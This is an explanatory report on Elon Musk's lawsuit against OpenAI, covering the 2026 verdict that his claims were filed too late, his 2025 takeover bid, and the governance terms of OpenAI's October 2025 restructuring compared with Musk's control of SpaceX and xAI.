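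### From the first lawsuit to the trial

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. He added Microsoft in November and asked Gonzalez Rogers to block an early version of OpenAI's restructuring. She refused in March 2025. To get an injunction he had to show he was likely to win, and she called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up".

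The following month she split the case into two phases. The first would cover the founders' promises and the charity, and the second would cover Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims. In January 2026 she refused to decide the charity claims without a trial, because the two sides disagreed about important facts.

Musk originally brought 26 claims. Four remained against OpenAI and its leaders: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense), fraud and constructive fraud. On 24 April, three days before the trial, the judge let him drop the two fraud claims, which he said he wanted to do to streamline the case (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He had also stopped asking for compensation for himself, so he could no longer get punitive damages for fraud, as Chat GPT Is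 Eating the World explained. Brockman's notes were most relevant to one of the dropped claims. The jury heard the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims, along with the claim against Microsoft.

### What Musk asked for

In January 2026 Musk was seeking more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself. His expert had estimated that up to $109.43 billion of the nonprofit's value came from Musk's contributions. Paying that much would have taken most of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake.

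On 7 April Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, said he would seek nothing for himself. He wanted the court to:

- hold OpenAI permanently to safety-first development and open research
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the business
- make the two men give their equity and other personal gains to the charity
- return everyone else's improper gains to the charity, including Microsoft's
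- reverse the for-profit restructuring, which he called the most fundamental request

Three days later OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush". It pointed out that Musk's lawyer had confirmed at a hearing on 13 March that Musk was seeking the same remedy, the payment to him, on all four claims. His January filing had mentioned a possible injunction, but only in general terms. OpenAI also quoted Musk's own nonprofit expert, who had testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. That testimony is hard to reconcile with a request that was mainly to reverse the 2025 transaction.

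The new list suits a case about a stolen charity much better than the old one did. It would also have removed the leaders of a competitor of Musk's own company. The judge had worried that Musk would use the trial to enrich himself, and Musk promised not to seek an award for "himself, xAI, or any fund that he controls", according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026).

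### The verdict

The trial began on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Musk had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it. Local News Matters reported that the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim.

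Each claim had its own cut-off date, which The American Bazaar lists. The date for Microsoft is later because Musk added the company to the suit later.

| Claim | Time allowed | Cut-off date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

The time limit for suing starts when a person discovers the harm or has good reason to. Musk said he discovered it in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the transfer of assets and how high the profit cap was.

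But Musk had learned a good deal before August 2021. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and the draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. After the announcement, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

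That last remark is very hard to reconcile with a discovery in 2023. Musk made it eleven months before the earliest cut-off, and it is more or less the accusation he later brought to court. The 2017 evidence had a similar drawback, because stressing that his co-founders' behaviour had alarmed him then made it seem that he had known even earlier. He may well not have known the full scale of what OpenAI had done, but the jury could reasonably think he knew enough to investigate or sue.

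Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". He wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He also accused Gonzalez Rogers of using the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She had said after the verdict that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot, DW reported. Musk is right that the verdict does not clear Altman and Brockman of the charge. But her remark was about the evidence on timing, which both sides had argued at length, and Musk lost that argument on the facts.

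### The appeal and the counterclaims

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when he knew is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. A party also normally has to wait to appeal until the trial court has finished with every claim, and the second phase of the case was still open. Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer expected to ask for permission to appeal sooner.

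OpenAI's counterclaims belong to that second phase. OpenAI accuses Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business, partly through his 2025 bid for the company. In an August 2025 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims and threw out Musk's racketeering claims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

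The latest reported steps came in July 2026. On 1 July, MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, would mediate the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and everything else that had no final judgment. On 10 July, Swift and Wilts's *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (2026) described a new order that could get Musk's antitrust claims heard, but noted that Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical of them.

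## The 2025 bid and who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI's counterclaims, which were still open in July 2026, rest partly on an offer Musk made early in the lawsuit. On 10 February 2025 his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Musk's lawyers called the offer serious, and OpenAI calls it a sham.

### What Musk offered to buy

The nonprofit had two employees and $22 million in cash and other assets, according to *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025), a New York Times report. But it governed a business with more than 2,000 employees and had a claim on the profits above the investors' caps. A buyer of its assets would presumably have acquired both control of the business and the claim on profits.

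Musk's AI company, xAI, was one of the bidders and could have merged with OpenAI after a deal (Clark and Metz, *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*, 2025). The others included Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, Vy Capital, Joe Lonsdale's firm 8VC and the talent agent Ari Emanuel's investment fund. Musk said the bidders would make OpenAI an "open-source, safety-focused force for good" again (SiliconANGLE, *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI*, 2025). Toberoff said the group would raise its bid and match any other (Capacity Media, *Musk’s $97.4bn bid to buy OpenAI falls short*, 2025). The offer had a deadline of 10 May (Mathews, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*, 2025).

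### How the bid raised the price of control

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The nonprofit would keep a stake and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. A charity can't give away something valuable, so the restructured company would have to compensate the nonprofit fairly for giving up control. But control of OpenAI had no market price, because nobody had tried to buy it.

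Some estimates put the nonprofit's worth at about $40 billion, according to Xataka On's *Sam Altman Had a Plan to Turn OpenAI Into a For-Profit Organization*. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* approached the question through the control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays to run a company instead of just owning shares in it. This is typically 20–30% of the company's value but can reach 70%. OpenAI was then discussing an investment with the Japanese firm SoftBank at a valuation of up to $300 billion, which gives these figures:

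| Basis for the nonprofit's price | Amount | Share of a $300 billion company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier estimates | $40 billion | 13% |
| Control premium of 20% | $60 billion | 20% |
| Musk's bid | $97.4 billion | 32% |
| Control premium of 70% | $210 billion | 70% |

The premium is the price of control alone and excludes the nonprofit's claim on future profits. Even so, Musk's bid was well within the range.

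Suppose OpenAI had planned to give the nonprofit shares worth $40 billion and now had to give it $97.4 billion. The extra $57 billion would have come from investors' and employees' stakes. Musk could therefore make the restructuring much more expensive for his competitor without buying anything.

The bid didn't set a legal minimum price. Fortune (2025) pointed out that a nonprofit's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, have no duty to take the best price. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025), a report on the board's decision, quoted Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor. He thought the board was on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing but could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets.

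On 12 February Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion and took the "for sale" sign off the charity's assets. Otherwise, they wrote, the charity should receive what an independent buyer would pay (quoted in The Hill's *Musk will drop OpenAI offer if it remains a nonprofit*, 2025). The board unanimously rejected the bid two days later, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, called it Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition".

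### Whether the bid was real

In its counterclaims, OpenAI lists several reasons to think Musk never meant to buy. The letter contained no evidence that the bidders had the money. The bidders said they had based the price on OpenAI's financial results and "projections", though OpenAI had never given them any projections. Toberoff gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board. OpenAI also alleges that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. SpaceX has also named vessels using names from Banks's books.

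Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. When Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022, he had not yet lined up the financing either, and his price of $54.20 a share contained a well-known cannabis joke. He still bought the company. Bidders also commonly send a letter of intent before inspecting a company's books.

Ron Baron's comments on CNBC are harder to dismiss. Baron, whose firm had signed the letter, said he had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. According to OpenAI, he suggested that the bid had been pitched to him as a way to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. Baron also admitted that he had done very little work on the project, so he may not have known what Musk intended.

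Two days after bidding, Musk offered to withdraw if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This is probably the best clue to his motive. Someone who mainly wanted to own OpenAI would be unlikely to make that offer, but it fits his stated aim of getting the charity a proper price, or of keeping it from selling at all. OpenAI answered that the bid undermined his own lawsuit, in which he argued that nobody could transfer the charity's assets for private gain. His lawyers' position was consistent, since a person can oppose a sale and still insist that any sale be at full price. However, it doesn't explain why the buyer should be a group that included his own AI company.

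Stopping the conversion would also have hurt a competitor. OpenAI disclosed in the same counterclaims that recent investors had insisted on terms that would release them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its structure. Musk bid six days after the hearing on his request to block the restructuring, before the judge had ruled.

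Musk stood to gain however the board responded to his bid. If it accepted, his group would get control of OpenAI. If it refused and went ahead with the conversion, the nonprofit would have a stronger case for a large stake. If it abandoned the conversion, OpenAI would find it harder to raise money. The bid looks more like a pressure tactic than an ordinary takeover attempt, though there is little reason to think Musk would have turned down the company if the board had accepted. In refusing to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, the judge found the allegations legally sufficient but did not decide whether they were true.

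### The removal of Altman in 2023

Musk accuses Altman and Microsoft of having already taken control. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to do so.

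The board reversed Altman's firing in less than a week. Brockman resigned, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Altman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who was on the board, signed a letter threatening to accept. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. On 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats.

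The directors legally controlled OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work for Altman's replacement. Microsoft had no vote, but it made the employees' threat to leave believable by giving them somewhere to go. This helped defeat the directors, though it didn't amount to control of OpenAI.

The New York Times reported that Altman then began to "stack" the board with allies. The board's membership in April 2025 only partly supports this. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, were also directors, and neither depended on Altman for a career. But another director, Fidji Simo, later went to work for him running OpenAI's products.

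Altman's honesty matters here because directors rely on the chief executive for much of what they know about a company. If he misleads them, they still have their legal powers but may not know when to use them. At the 2026 trial, a day after Sutskever confirmed his memo accusing Altman of lying, Altman told the jury that he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury didn't have to decide who was right. OpenAI answers the 2023 directors with a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board received in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

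In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, that OpenAI's leaders had relied on it to recruit people like them, and that giving it up would break promises to staff and donors. The employees would not gain a company from the case, so their argument is more persuasive than the same argument from Musk, although some had moved to OpenAI's competitors.

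OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and that the business would become a public benefit corporation, as other AI companies had. The following month, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a group of nonprofits and labour leaders with similar worries had "serious misconceptions" about the planned changes. The former employees were worried about whether the nonprofit would keep control of the business. OpenAI's replies were accurate about the nonprofit's survival, but a charity can survive as a shareholder without controlling the company.

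### The October 2025 restructuring

In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. According to Delaware, it did so after "engagement and prompting" from Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Jennings had a say because OpenAI is a Delaware charity, and the state's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

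The revised restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft 27%, a figure that Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) also reported. Employees and other investors hold the rest. Altman expected shares under the earlier plan, according to eWeek, but he reportedly received none in October. Neither state's terms mention a stake for him.

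The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, more than Musk had offered, and the nonprofit also kept control. The stake was smaller than the 32% implied by his bid at a $300 billion valuation, but Musk's price had included control. The nonprofit clearly did better than it would have by selling to him. It is unclear how much his bid contributed to that result, because the two attorneys general were already reviewing the restructuring when he made it.

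The nonprofit's power over the company comes from special Class N shares and not from the size of its stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement set out the main terms:

- Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
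- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

These powers are substantial, and Microsoft has none of them. However, both states describe the nonprofit's power to appoint directors as "sole" but don't use that word for its power to remove them, so other shareholders could have a part in removals. The nonprofit's board can also give up its Class N shares. California would get advance notice of a change of control, but the agreement doesn't give the state an automatic veto.

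The bigger weakness is that the two boards can have nearly the same members. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit needed only two directors who were not also on the company's board, one of them Kolter. The rest can sit on both, so they may be supervising themselves. California requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, but that seems unlikely to make much difference in a serious conflict.

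The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the directors' attempt to do so in November 2023, although their failure does little to help OpenAI's case. The new terms would give a future board clearer authority to stop a dangerous product, but they don't address the staff's threat to leave, which defeated the old board.

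The same deal loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as cloud supplier, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. It owns about a quarter of the shares but cannot appoint directors, so it does not control the company. Altman has no formal control either, but he probably has more effective control than anyone else, since the only board that tried to dismiss him failed.

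A 26% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $220 billion at the company's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion. However, the nonprofit's and Microsoft's percentages have probably fallen since October 2025, because new investors usually receive new shares. On 8 June OpenAI confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing unfinished safety work, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). A listing would not necessarily change who appoints the directors, because the nonprofit must approve most new kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors.

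### Musk's control of his own AI company

Musk's position at xAI is much simpler, because he controls it through SpaceX. SpaceX, which he already controlled, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and then prepared to go public. Ordinary investors would get Class A shares with one vote each, while insiders hold Class B shares with ten. Musk would have about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that June.

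SpaceX's Class B shareholders elect a majority of its board. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. Musk holds most of the Class B shares, so he can't be removed without his own votes. When other insiders sell their Class B shares, the shares convert to Class A unless Musk buys them, as Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) explains. Their sales can therefore increase his share of Class B.

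Because one person controls SpaceX, it can also use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules, including the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. OpenAI's agreement with California requires such a majority on OpenAI's board.

Musk told the jury in 2026 that he had expected to lose his initial control of OpenAI as investors came in. His plan to raise about $75 billion from new investors at SpaceX would have reduced his share of the votes there from about 85% to 82.4%.
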